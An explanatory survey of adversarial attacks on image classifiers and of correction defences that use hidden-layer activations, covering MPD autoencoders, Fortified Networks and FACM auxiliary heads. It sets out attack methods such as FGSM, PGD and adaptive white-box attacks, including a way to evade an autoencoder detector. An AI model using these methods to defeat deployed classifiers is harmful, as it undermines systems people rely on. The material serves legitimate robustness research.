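# Using hidden-layer activations to recover from adversarial misclassification

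## How adversarial inputs mislead a classifier, and what its hidden layers offer

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs but often fail when someone has deliberately altered the image. They are usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers under attack, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of the test images correctly. An attacker who can change every pixel value by about 3% of its range reduces that to 0.0%, even though the altered pictures look almost the same to a person.

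An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the label. One family of defences is based on the guess that some of these numbers still indicate the right class when the label is wrong, and uses them to override the output.

### From pixels to a label

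A classifier network is a chain of layers, which Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) write as f(x) = gₙ ∘ … ∘ g₂ ∘ g₁(x) in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The first layer, g₁, takes the image x as a list of numbers, and each later layer takes the previous layer's output. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The outputs of the layers before the last one are the hidden-layer activations.

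The last layer produces the logits, one raw score z per class. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and frog into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. It keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit also has the highest probability and is the classifier's answer. To change that answer, an attacker only has to raise the logit of one wrong class above that of the correct class.

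### The perturbation and its budget

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) gives the standard definition of a successful adversarial perturbation. For a classifier f and an image x with true class y, a perturbation δ succeeds if the largest logit of f(x + δ) belongs to a class other than y and δ lies in a permitted set. That set is almost always a ball containing every δ whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. On CIFAR-10 the usual limits are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight brightness steps out of 255, for each colour of each pixel) and 0.5 in ℓ2.

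Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation the attacker is allowed to make. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. Most disputes about defences in this field concern how far that bound was above the true robust accuracy.

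*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single weighted sum to explain how a 3% change can have such a large effect. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. For a fixed ε, this change grows with the number of inputs, so it can be larger for bigger images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with ε = 8/255 and an invented average weight size of 0.01, the sum rises by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size, with each sign equally likely, would typically change the sum by less than 0.02 because most of the individual changes cancel out.

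Deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues built on it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction of change in each pixel value raises the loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, FGSM caused an error rate of 87.15%, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%, so high confidence at the output does not show that an input is clean. The attack used ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, which is not comparable with 8/255.

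Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the limit. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the ball. With ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that keeps moving one way reaches the limit after at most eight steps and stays there. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone would not do much better than PGD.

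### Full-budget, smallest-change and query-only attacks

PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, even after the label has flipped, so the resulting input usually lies well inside the wrong class's decision region. AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, also uses a fixed perturbation budget. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack called FAB, and the query-only Square attack. FAB looks for small perturbations, but the final score counts a successful perturbation of any size within the budget.

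Other attacks minimise the norm of δ subject to the predicted class changing, as formulated in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020), rather than using a fixed budget. DeepFool treats the classifier as if it were linear near the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary under that assumption, and repeats until the label changes. The ℓ2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖₂ + c·f(x + δ), where f is here a penalty that stays positive until the attack reaches its target class and c is the penalty's weight. Both attacks stop just past the boundary, although Carlini-Wagner has a setting, zero by default, that pushes the image further.

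A wrong label is easier to repair when the wrong class leads by only a small margin. If the wrong logit leads by 3.01 to 3.00, as it might in a DeepFool example, then blurring the image, adding noise or passing it through almost any second network has a fair chance of restoring the correct label. The same treatment may do nothing to a PGD example on which the wrong logit leads by ten. A defence that recovers 90% of DeepFool images has therefore passed a much easier test than one that recovers 60% of PGD images at 8/255.

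Query-only attacks use the classifier's outputs and don't need its gradients. Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it makes the scores less favourable to the true class. NATTACK uses the outputs to learn a distribution of perturbations that tend to succeed. These attacks are generally weaker than gradient attacks when good gradients are available, but very useful when a defence has made the gradients unreliable.

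### What the attacker knows

Vacanti and Van Looveren group attackers by what they know. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture, weights and gradients but not its defence. A white-box attacker also knows the defence and can compute gradients through the classifier and defence together. A system that withstands white-box attackers also withstands the other two, because a white-box attacker can use any attack available to them.

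Grey-box results need careful interpretation when a defence uses hidden-layer activations. A grey-box attacker computes the perturbation against the undefended classifier, aiming only to change the final label, and so has no reason to disturb the activations the defence uses. A good grey-box score shows only that the defence can correct errors caused by attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. A stronger test is an adaptive attack, which is a white-box attack designed for the particular defence. Running an off-the-shelf attack on the defended system is often not enough, mainly because of gradient masking.

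A defence masks its gradients when the local gradient no longer leads towards nearby adversarial examples. The examples still exist, and the attack walks past them. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a range of CIFAR-10 networks for this, and these four show how different it can look:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Query-only (SPSA) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
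| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28 | 93.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on PGD examples at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

All the attacks in the table have a budget of 8/255. The network trained on FGSM examples is more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, which is suspicious, and PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found that in masked networks it rises sharply very close to the image and then falls. FGSM takes a single large step, which carries it past this peak.

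Feature Scatter is the more worrying row. PGD with 25 steps and a query-only attack both put its accuracy under attack at about 67%, which is far too high. The usual warning signs of overestimated robustness are that query-only attacks beat gradient attacks, that a larger budget does no extra harm, and that an attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images. Checking for these signs catches many cases but largely missed this one. The large gap between the FGSM and AutoAttack results revealed the problem.

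Randomness can also spoil gradients. If a defence adds fresh noise on every run, the gradient from a single run may not help the attacker. The standard response is Expectation over Transformation (EoT), in which the attacker runs the defence many times on the same input, averages the gradients and steps along the average. Croce and colleagues caution that EoT often works but may not be enough, and that robust accuracy is hard to define when the same image can get different labels on different runs. They therefore exclude randomised classifiers from the leaderboard. They also exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero and those that solve an optimisation problem at prediction time.

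### Adversarial training, the baseline

Any defence that reads hidden layers has to compete with a more direct method, which is to train the network on adversarial examples labelled with their true class. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, a PGD attack on each training image handles the inner maximization, and ordinary training on the attacked images handles the outer minimization. Training on attacked images protects a network much better than training on images with random noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on FGSM examples, its error rate on new FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%.

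Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10, and the leaderboard now lists their network at 44.04% under AutoAttack. The top entry today, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, on 300 million synthetic images from a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise). Their record has held for more than two years. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), an October survey of networks with provable robustness, still lists 74% as the state of the art. The best network in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reached 72.03%.

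MeanSparse adds an operator to Bartoldson's network that flattens small variations in the hidden-layer activations. It has the only higher reported score, 75.28% under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model on that basis. A later attack, adapted to the operator, replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. This attack reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without the operator.

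Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their adversarial training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their record network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 also judged that 727 of the 2,629 attacked images the network got wrong no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The study was small, but it suggests that a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change which object an image shows. The same ceiling need not apply to a defence that repairs an ordinary network's mistakes, because attacks on an ordinary network mostly succeed without changing the visible content, while attacks on a robust network like theirs have to change it.

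Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. Across the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. These drawbacks are a reason to try a correction module, an added component that makes a second prediction, meant to replace the classifier's output when an attack has misled it. A designer can attach the module to an already trained classifier and hope to keep most of its accuracy on clean images.

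### What the hidden layers offer

The case for reading hidden layers is that an adversarial perturbation grows as it passes through the network. It is tiny at the input but must be large enough at the output to reorder the logits. If it grows gradually, it disturbs early layers less than the output.

In a toy network where every layer triples a disturbance, a change of 0.01 at the input grows to 0.03 after the first layer, 0.09 after the second, 0.27 after the third and 0.81 after the fourth. If the correct class led by 0.5 at the output, a change of 0.81 against it is enough to flip the label. A second classifier that reads the first layer receives a disturbance of only 0.03. If flipping its label also takes a change of 0.5, it still classifies the input correctly.

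The numbers in this example are invented, and the example leaves out a good deal. The network also rescales the useful signal, so the size of a disturbance matters only relative to the distance between classes in the same layer. If the differences between cats and dogs also triple at each layer, the early layer has no advantage. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a version of this effect when they perturbed hidden layers during training. Networks with unbounded activations learned to make those activations very large, which made the perturbations small by comparison.

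How much a perturbation grows as it passes through a layer also depends on its direction. A layer may triple the size of one perturbation and shrink another, and the attacker chooses which to use. Early layers also mostly encode edges, colours and textures and do not yet separate the classes, so a classifier that reads them will make more mistakes on clean images than one that reads later layers.

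The most serious omission is the attacker's aim. In the toy network, the perturbation barely changes the first layer because the attacker was targeting the fourth. An attacker who knows about the second classifier can include its output in the loss and look for a perturbation that flips both classifications. The amplification argument doesn't establish how hard that is. It might be much harder than fooling the first classifier alone, if the two classifiers depend on different features of the image, or it might be barely harder.

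Huang and colleagues found some evidence that recoverable information survives inside a network. They took the activations that feed the final layer of CIFAR-10 classifiers and kept only the directions along which clean images vary most. As they added directions back, accuracy on adversarial examples first rose and then fell. In one adversarially trained network, it peaked at nine directions, while clean accuracy needed fourteen to recover almost fully. They interpret this as a hint that perturbations act disproportionately through the minor directions. The result is suggestive, but the pattern varied with the training recipe, and an attacker who knew that the minor directions had been removed could target the major ones instead.

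A defence can use this kind of information to detect adversarial inputs or to correct their classification. A detector only flags an input and leaves the response to be decided elsewhere. Correction is harder because it has to return the right class, and knowing that "truck" is wrong still leaves nine candidates on CIFAR-10. A detector that is too sensitive produces false alarms, while a correction module that changes predictions too readily turns right answers into wrong ones, which lowers clean accuracy. Some systems combine the two and correct only the inputs they flag.

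Many correction modules contain an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder builds a full-sized output from that list. A plain autoencoder is trained to make its output match the input pixel by pixel. Fine detail that doesn't fit in the shorter list is lost, and the designer hopes this includes the perturbation.

It is also possible to compare what the classifier makes of the two images, and for that one needs a measure of distance between sets of class probabilities. The common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

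D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ · log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q assigns lower probability to classes that are likely under P. If P = (0.9, 0.1), it is about 0.04 for Q = (0.8, 0.2) and about 1.76 for Q = (0.1, 0.9). Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so KL divergence is not a true distance.

A correction module uses hidden-layer activations in one of two ways. The simpler is to compute a second prediction directly from them with an auxiliary classifier, or head. This is a small extra network, often a single linear layer, that maps the activations of one hidden layer to its own set of logits. A defence with heads on several layers also needs a decision fusion rule to combine their predictions into one.

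The alternative is to reconstruct the image with a conditional autoencoder, which takes the classifier's activations as side information, and then classify the reconstruction. The activations might contain evidence about the true class that the altered pixels obscure. But they are also computed from the altered image, so an attacker who knows the design can try to corrupt both the pixels and the activations with one perturbation. Some defences, such as FACM, use both heads and conditional autoencoders.

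## Matching prediction distributions: an autoencoder trained through the classifier

Autoencoder-based correction modules like FACM's go back to a method that Vacanti and Van Looveren of the software company Seldon published in 2020. Their method, matching prediction distributions (MPD), adds an autoencoder to a trained classifier without changing the classifier. When an input looks suspicious, the classifier labels the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the input.

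Earlier defences, such as *MagNet* (2017), also used autoencoders. MagNet combined detectors with a "reformer" that pushes inputs towards the region where ordinary images lie. Its autoencoders were trained to reproduce their input pixels, which Vacanti and Van Looveren argue is the wrong objective.

### The trouble with copying pixels

A plain autoencoder A learns to minimise the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction, ‖x − A(x)‖². An adversarial perturbation changes the pixels slightly and the classifier's output a lot, but this loss measures only the change in the pixels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a copy that is perfect except for a perturbation of 8/255 has a mean squared error of at most 0.001. That is almost as low as the error of a perfect copy of the clean image, even if the classifier labels one "truck" and the other "cat". Minimising this loss therefore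 does not train the autoencoder to remove the perturbation.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, had already run into this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave their networks more help than a plain autoencoder gets, by training them on attacked images with the clean originals as targets. One network was an ordinary autoencoder with a narrow middle. Another, a U-net, had extra connections that carry fine detail around the narrow part. They tested both with a budget of 4/255 against an attacker who was unaware of the denoiser:

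| Denoiser | Loss | Mean pixel error on attacked images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.018 | 76.7% | 14.5% |
| Autoencoder | Pixels | 0.036 | 58.3% | 51.4% |
| U-net | Pixels | 0.014 | 75.3% | 20.0% |
| U-net | Logits | – | 76.2% | 75.2% |

The pixel-trained U-net came much closer to the clean image than the autoencoder did, but the classifier labeled far fewer of the U-net's outputs correctly. The autoencoder removed more of the attack's effect but also lost detail that the classifier needed on clean images. Training with a pixel loss seems to produce a copy that is either too blurred or so faithful to the input that it keeps much of the attack.

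To find out why the U-net failed, Liao and colleagues measured how far its outputs disturbed each layer of the classifier, relative to the size of the activations for the clean image. The disturbance was small in the pixels but grew layer by layer, and at the top it was close to that of an undefended adversarial example. The disturbance from random noise was far smaller at the top. Because the measure is relative, a general rescaling of the activations cannot explain the growth. The result is therefore evidence for the amplification that the toy network illustrated, although it comes from only 30 images.

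Training the same U-net to match the classifier's logits on the clean image raised accuracy under attack from 20.0% to 75.2% (last row of the table). The denoised images now contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones, so the U-net was making images easier to classify correctly rather than restoring the original picture.

### Training against the classifier's own output

MPD also trains through the classifier but uses no adversarial examples. For each clean training image x, the frozen classifier computes its class probabilities M(x). The autoencoder compresses the image, which on CIFAR-10 means going from 3,072 pixel values to 40 numbers, and decodes those into a new image A(x). The same classifier then computes M(A(x)), and training adjusts the autoencoder's weights θ to bring the two sets of probabilities together:

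min over θ of D(M(x) ‖ M(A(x)))

D is the KL divergence. The gradient passes back through the classifier, but only the autoencoder's weights change. Training needs no class labels because the classifier's predictions serve as the target. Since the loss contains no pixel term, the reconstruction need not resemble the input, and on CIFAR-10 it looks like noise at first glance. Seldon's open-source version includes a pixel loss, but its default weight is zero, according to the documentation, *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*.

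An autoencoder that reproduced the output of the classifier M perfectly on every possible input would also reproduce its wrong output on adversarial examples, and so would correct nothing. MPD relies on the outputs matching for clean images, which the autoencoder was trained on, but not for attacked ones. Vacanti and Van Looveren's explanation for this difference is that the attacker tuned the perturbation to the decision boundaries around x, while the reconstruction lies elsewhere in the space of images, where the boundaries have a different shape.

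Together, the autoencoder and the classifier form a second classifier, M(A(x)). It agrees with the original on ordinary images but makes different mistakes under attack. The defence works as long as adversarial examples made for M don't transfer to M(A(x)). The loss doesn't enforce this, so only experiments can show how often it holds.

### From a score to a corrected class

The disagreement between the two predictions also serves as a detector. Vacanti and Van Looveren define the adversarial score as

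S(x) = D(M(x) ‖ M(A(x)))

and compare it with a threshold t, which they set from clean images alone by fixing the share of false alarms they will accept. If S(x) is at or below t, the system returns the classifier's label for x. If S(x) is above t, it returns the classifier's label for A(x). In a typical successful correction, M(x) favours "truck", M(A(x)) favours "cat", the score is high and the system answers "cat".

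Temperature scaling makes the comparison sharper. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This gives the autoencoder a clearer target when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes, as it does more on CIFAR-10 than on handwritten digits. If the temperature is too low, however, the classifier's wrong predictions also get probabilities near one, and the autoencoder is trained without labels that could correct them.

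A further extension brings in one hidden layer. It takes that layer's activations F(x), applies a linear layer and a softmax to get y(x) = softmax(W·F(x) + b), and adds a second divergence to the loss:

D(M(x) ‖ M(A(x))) + λ · D(y(x) ‖ y(A(x)))

The weight λ sets how much the hidden layer counts. The reconstruction now has to produce values similar to the original input's in the classifier's hidden layer as well as at its output. The adversarial score also includes the hidden-layer divergence.

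y has the form of an auxiliary classifier but doesn't predict classes. It is trained without labels, and for ResNet-56, the stronger of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers tested, it has 20 outputs even though CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Vacanti and Van Looveren write the loss as a minimum over W and b too. If W is zero, y is the same for every image and the new term vanishes, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that y carries any information about the class. The autoencoder's only input is still the image. FACM later fed activations to an autoencoder of this kind as side information, and CARSO rebuilds the image from activations alone.

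### What it recovered when the attacker ignored it

The main tests were grey-box. ResNet-56 has a clean accuracy of 93.15%. Besides Carlini-Wagner and FGSM, the tests included SLIDE, an iterative attack that changes only the pixel values with the largest gradients. These are the accuracies after the autoencoder has reconstructed every attacked image:

| Attack | No defence | Pixel loss | Output loss | With temperature scaling | With hidden-layer term |
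|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00% | 16.50% | 80.48% | 81.41% | 81.53% |
| SLIDE | 0.00% | 16.59% | 81.59% | 82.65% | 83.60% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 1.40% | 16.15% | 78.75% | 78.82% | 79.57% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 0.00% | 16.15% | 77.72% | 77.52% | 78.99% |

Changing the loss raised accuracy against Carlini-Wagner by 64 percentage points. The pixel-trained autoencoder more likely did worse because its reconstructions were too blurred for ResNet-56 to classify than because it copied the perturbation. With only 40 numbers to describe an image, it could hardly have preserved so faint a pattern, and its accuracy didn't change when the FGSM budget tripled. A simpler classifier, with a clean accuracy of 80.24%, still labelled 60.22% of Carlini-Wagner images correctly after pixel-trained reconstruction. Vacanti and Van Looveren don't report how accurately ResNet-56 classifies clean images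 after pixel-trained reconstruction, which would show whether blur was the cause. The U-net on ImageNet is better evidence that a pixel loss lets perturbations through.

The hidden layer added only 1.05 points of accuracy against Carlini-Wagner and 2.01 against SLIDE, so it contributed little to MPD's success. Temperature scaling, which uses no hidden layer, gained about as much against Carlini-Wagner. Of the four layers that Vacanti and Van Looveren tried, the earliest raised Carlini-Wagner accuracy by 0.01 points and the latest by 1.05. This difference is only weak evidence about whether early layers preserve information about the true class, because the autoencoder never receives their activations.

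The FGSM results also look odd, because tripling the attack's budget lowered the defence's score by only about a point. The experimental settings list 1,000 iterations for FGSM, a one-step attack, which suggests that the software searched for the smallest step that changed the label and stopped there. If so, these images lie just past the decision boundary, like the Carlini-Wagner ones, and are an easy test. Vacanti and Van Looveren didn't test PGD at 8/255, so their figures can't be compared with the leaderboard's.

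The table also leaves out the detector. In practice, the detector has to select which images to reconstruct, and an adversarial example that scores below its threshold keeps its wrong label. Alibi Detect's *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, a worked example from Seldon's software library, tests the full procedure on 1,600 clean and 400 Carlini-Wagner images, with a threshold of 2.67 that flags 5% of clean test images. Accuracy over the batch rises from 73.80% to 82.05%, a net gain of 165 correct answers. The detector would have flagged about 80 of the clean images. Even if all of those lost a correct label, the procedure corrected at most about 245 of the 400 attacked images, or 61%, compared with 80% when it reconstructs them all.

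The attack tends to stop at the boundary, which may explain part of the shortfall. If the classifier gives the wrong class 51% and the right one 49%, and after reconstruction gives the right class 99%, the correction would work. But the score would be only 1.66, below the threshold, so the system wouldn't apply it. A lower threshold would catch more such images but also send more clean ones through the autoencoder. Vacanti and Van Looveren don't report how reconstruction affects clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so we don't know how much accuracy a lower threshold would lose.

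### When the attacker includes the autoencoder

In the white-box tests, Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE reduced accuracy on reconstructed images to almost 0% on every dataset Vacanti and Van Looveren tried, as one would expect if M(A(x)) is just a second classifier with no protection of its own. Athalye and Carlini had already defeated the logit-trained U-net in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). They ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier, without adapting it, and cut accuracy to 0% with a budget of 4/255.

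Vacanti and Van Looveren offer three replies. One is that these attacks hardly affect the original classifier. ResNet-56 by itself still labels 90.57% of the white-box Carlini-Wagner images and 92.26% of the SLIDE images correctly. But the attacker aimed only at the reconstruction and had no reason to fool the classifier as well.

Their second reply is that detection still partly works. They measure it by the AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. On CIFAR-10 the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.77 for Carlini-Wagner and from 0.89 to 0.73 for SLIDE. This is still somewhat useful for a system that rejects flagged inputs or sends them to a person, but it makes matters worse for MPD's own correction procedure. The classifier is right about the attacked image and wrong about its reconstruction, so the two predictions disagree,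 the score is high, and the system replaces the right answer with the wrong one.

The third reply uses copies of the autoencoder saved earlier in training. When they replaced the attacked autoencoder with one of these copies, accuracy on the same images went back up to 67.59% for Carlini-Wagner and 73.87% for SLIDE. They therefore propose classifying flagged inputs by a weighted vote among several saved copies and the original classifier, so that an attacker would have to fool a weighted majority.

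But the swap tests an attacker who didn't know about the other copies. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, had already shown that an attacker can defeat unknown autoencoders. MagNet picks its reformer at random from a collection, and on CIFAR-10 one of its detectors compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction, much as MPD's score does. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders and searched for small perturbations that fooled the classifier behind all of them without triggering the detectors. They also required a slightly larger margin than necessary so that the perturbations would transfer to other autoencoders. The attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images against autoencoders that weren't used in the search. The average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 0.30 to 0.45.

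MagNet's autoencoders reproduce pixels, so their reconstructions stay close to the input and to each other. Reconstructions from different copies of MPD's autoencoder might vary more, which would make it harder to find one perturbation that works against all of them. An attacker who optimises against many copies at once might still find one, but this has not been tested.

An attack on the classifier, detector and autoencoder together has two ways to win. It can fool the reconstruction and push the score above the threshold, so that the system uses the wrong answer. Or it can fool the classifier and keep the score below the threshold, so that the system never looks for a correction. For the second route, the attacker picks a wrong class k and minimises

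L(M(x + δ), k) + L(M(A(x + δ)), k)

over all perturbations δ within the budget. If both predictions settle on k with similar confidence, the score is low without any further effort, because it measures only disagreement. Where it stays too high, the attacker can add a penalty for exceeding t. Against the vote, the sum would include a term for each saved copy.

To count as robust, MPD would have to give the right final label on a large share of test images when both routes fail, at a stated perturbation budget such as 8/255. Even then, a later attack might break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

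### Repairing activations inside the network

MPD changes the image and leaves the network alone. Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, had tried the reverse, with small autoencoders between the layers that repair the activations as they pass through. A fortified layer takes the activations h, adds random noise n, and passes on

h′ = Decoder(Encoder(h + n))

These are denoising autoencoders, which learn to recover a clean signal from a noisy one. In theory, when the noise is small, a well-trained one moves its input towards more common values, so unusual activations should move back towards those that ordinary images produce. The theory gives no guarantee for activations far from the training data. The activations may also move towards the wrong class, since the nearest familiar ones may belong to trucks when the picture shows a cat.

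Lamb and colleagues therefore train on adversarial examples as well. One loss term trains each autoencoder to recover clean activations from noisy ones, and another trains it to turn the activations of an attacked image into those of the clean original. They add both terms to ordinary adversarial training and train the whole network together. This loses MPD's main convenience, which is that it works on an already trained classifier.

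Lamb and colleagues argue for working on hidden layers because unusual points are easier to recognise there than among raw pixels. On small networks for handwritten digits, they compared autoencoders' reconstruction errors on adversarial and clean images. With smaller autoencoders, the errors still differed between the two when the autoencoders worked on hidden layers, but soon stopped differing when they worked on pixels. Lamb and colleagues also point out that by the later layers, an attack may have turned the activations into normal ones for the wrong class, which leaves nothing unusual to repair. They therefore suggest fortifying several layers.

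The gains were small. On CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 0.03 (close to 8/255), adversarial training alone reached 79.34% accuracy, adding an autoencoder on the pixels raised it to 79.77%, and adding one on a hidden layer instead raised it to 81.80%. With perturbations ten times as large (ε = 0.3), the fortified network still scored 80.47%, when a reliable test of robustness should have shown accuracy collapsing. The networks were trained on the same FGSM attack used to test them, and robustness gained that way can vanish under PGD, as it did for Gomes's FGSM-trained network.

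On handwritten digits, fortification raised FGSM accuracy from 96.36% to 97.97%, but almost all of that gain disappeared without the loss term for attacked images. Lamb and colleagues then found that plain adversarial training reached 99.2% with a slightly different activation function, and concluded that their baselines had been too weak.

A follow-up, *State-Reification Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2019), supplied the missing PGD tests on CIFAR-10. It put an autoencoder after every convolutional layer of a small network and compared it with an adversarially trained network of equal size. Under 200 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, accuracy was 41.5% with the autoencoders and 32.2% without. The paper also tested whether the autoencoders were only making the attacker's gradients less useful, which is called gradient masking. In separate runs, an attack that ignored the autoencoders when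 computing gradients was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 67.1% instead of 40.1%. Removing the random noise from the attack lowered accuracy to 38.2%, compared with 33.4% for the comparison network. Some of the apparent benefit was therefore gradient masking, but most of it remained.

The benefit nearly disappeared in tests on larger networks, which used a single autoencoder. The autoencoder raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 37.87% to 39.20% on one ResNet and from 43.28% to 44.06% on a wider one.

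## FACM: auxiliary classifiers and conditional autoencoders on hidden layers

MPD made little use of the classifier's hidden layers, since its autoencoder received only the image. *FACM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) relies on them much more. It attaches a small auxiliary classifier, or head, to each of several hidden layers and uses the heads' predictions in two kinds of correction module. One kind combines a head's prediction with the main classifier's, and the other gives the heads' predictions to an MPD-style autoencoder as side information. A separate decision module then combines the correction modules' predictions. FACM stands for "Feature Analysis and Conditional Matching prediction distribution", after the two kinds of correction module.

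Like MPD, FACM works on an already trained classifier. Yang and colleagues first train the classifier, then train the heads for 10 passes through the training data and the autoencoders for 30.

### A classifier on each hidden layer

Each head is a single fully connected layer, which computes every class score as a weighted sum of all the activations in one hidden layer. If lᵢ(x) stands for the activations of hidden layer i, the head's output is

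fᵢ(lᵢ(x)) = softmax(Wᵢ·lᵢ(x) + bᵢ)

For a layer with 16,384 activations and ten classes, W has 163,840 weights and b has ten offsets. Training adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy on labelled images:

min over Wᵢ, bᵢ of E[ −log pᵢ(y) ]

Here pᵢ(y) is the probability that the head gives to the true class y. The cross-entropy is 0.22 if that probability is 0.8, and 2.30 if it is 0.1.

The head's prediction doesn't replace the main classifier's. Yang and colleagues place the two outputs end to end, an operation written ⊕, and pass them through a further trained layer φᵢ:

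min over the weights of φᵢ of E[ L(φᵢ(f(x) ⊕ fᵢ(lᵢ(x))), y) ]

L is again the cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, φᵢ maps 20 numbers to 10. Each hidden layer with a head gives one such module, which Yang and colleagues call feature analysis (FA).

Suppose an attack has changed the main classifier's answer for a picture of a cat to "truck", while a head on an earlier layer still favours "cat". The numbers are invented, and φᵢ simply adds the two sets of probabilities, with different weights in the last two columns:

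| Class | Main classifier | Head | Sum with equal weights | Sum with the classifier weighted 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.35 | 0.80 | **1.15** | 2.20 |
| Truck | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.70 | **2.50** |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The head corrects the prediction with equal weights but not with weights of 4 to 1. A stronger attack can defeat even equal weights. If the main classifier gave "truck" 0.99 and "cat" 0.01, the sums would be 1.09 for "truck" and 0.81 for "cat".

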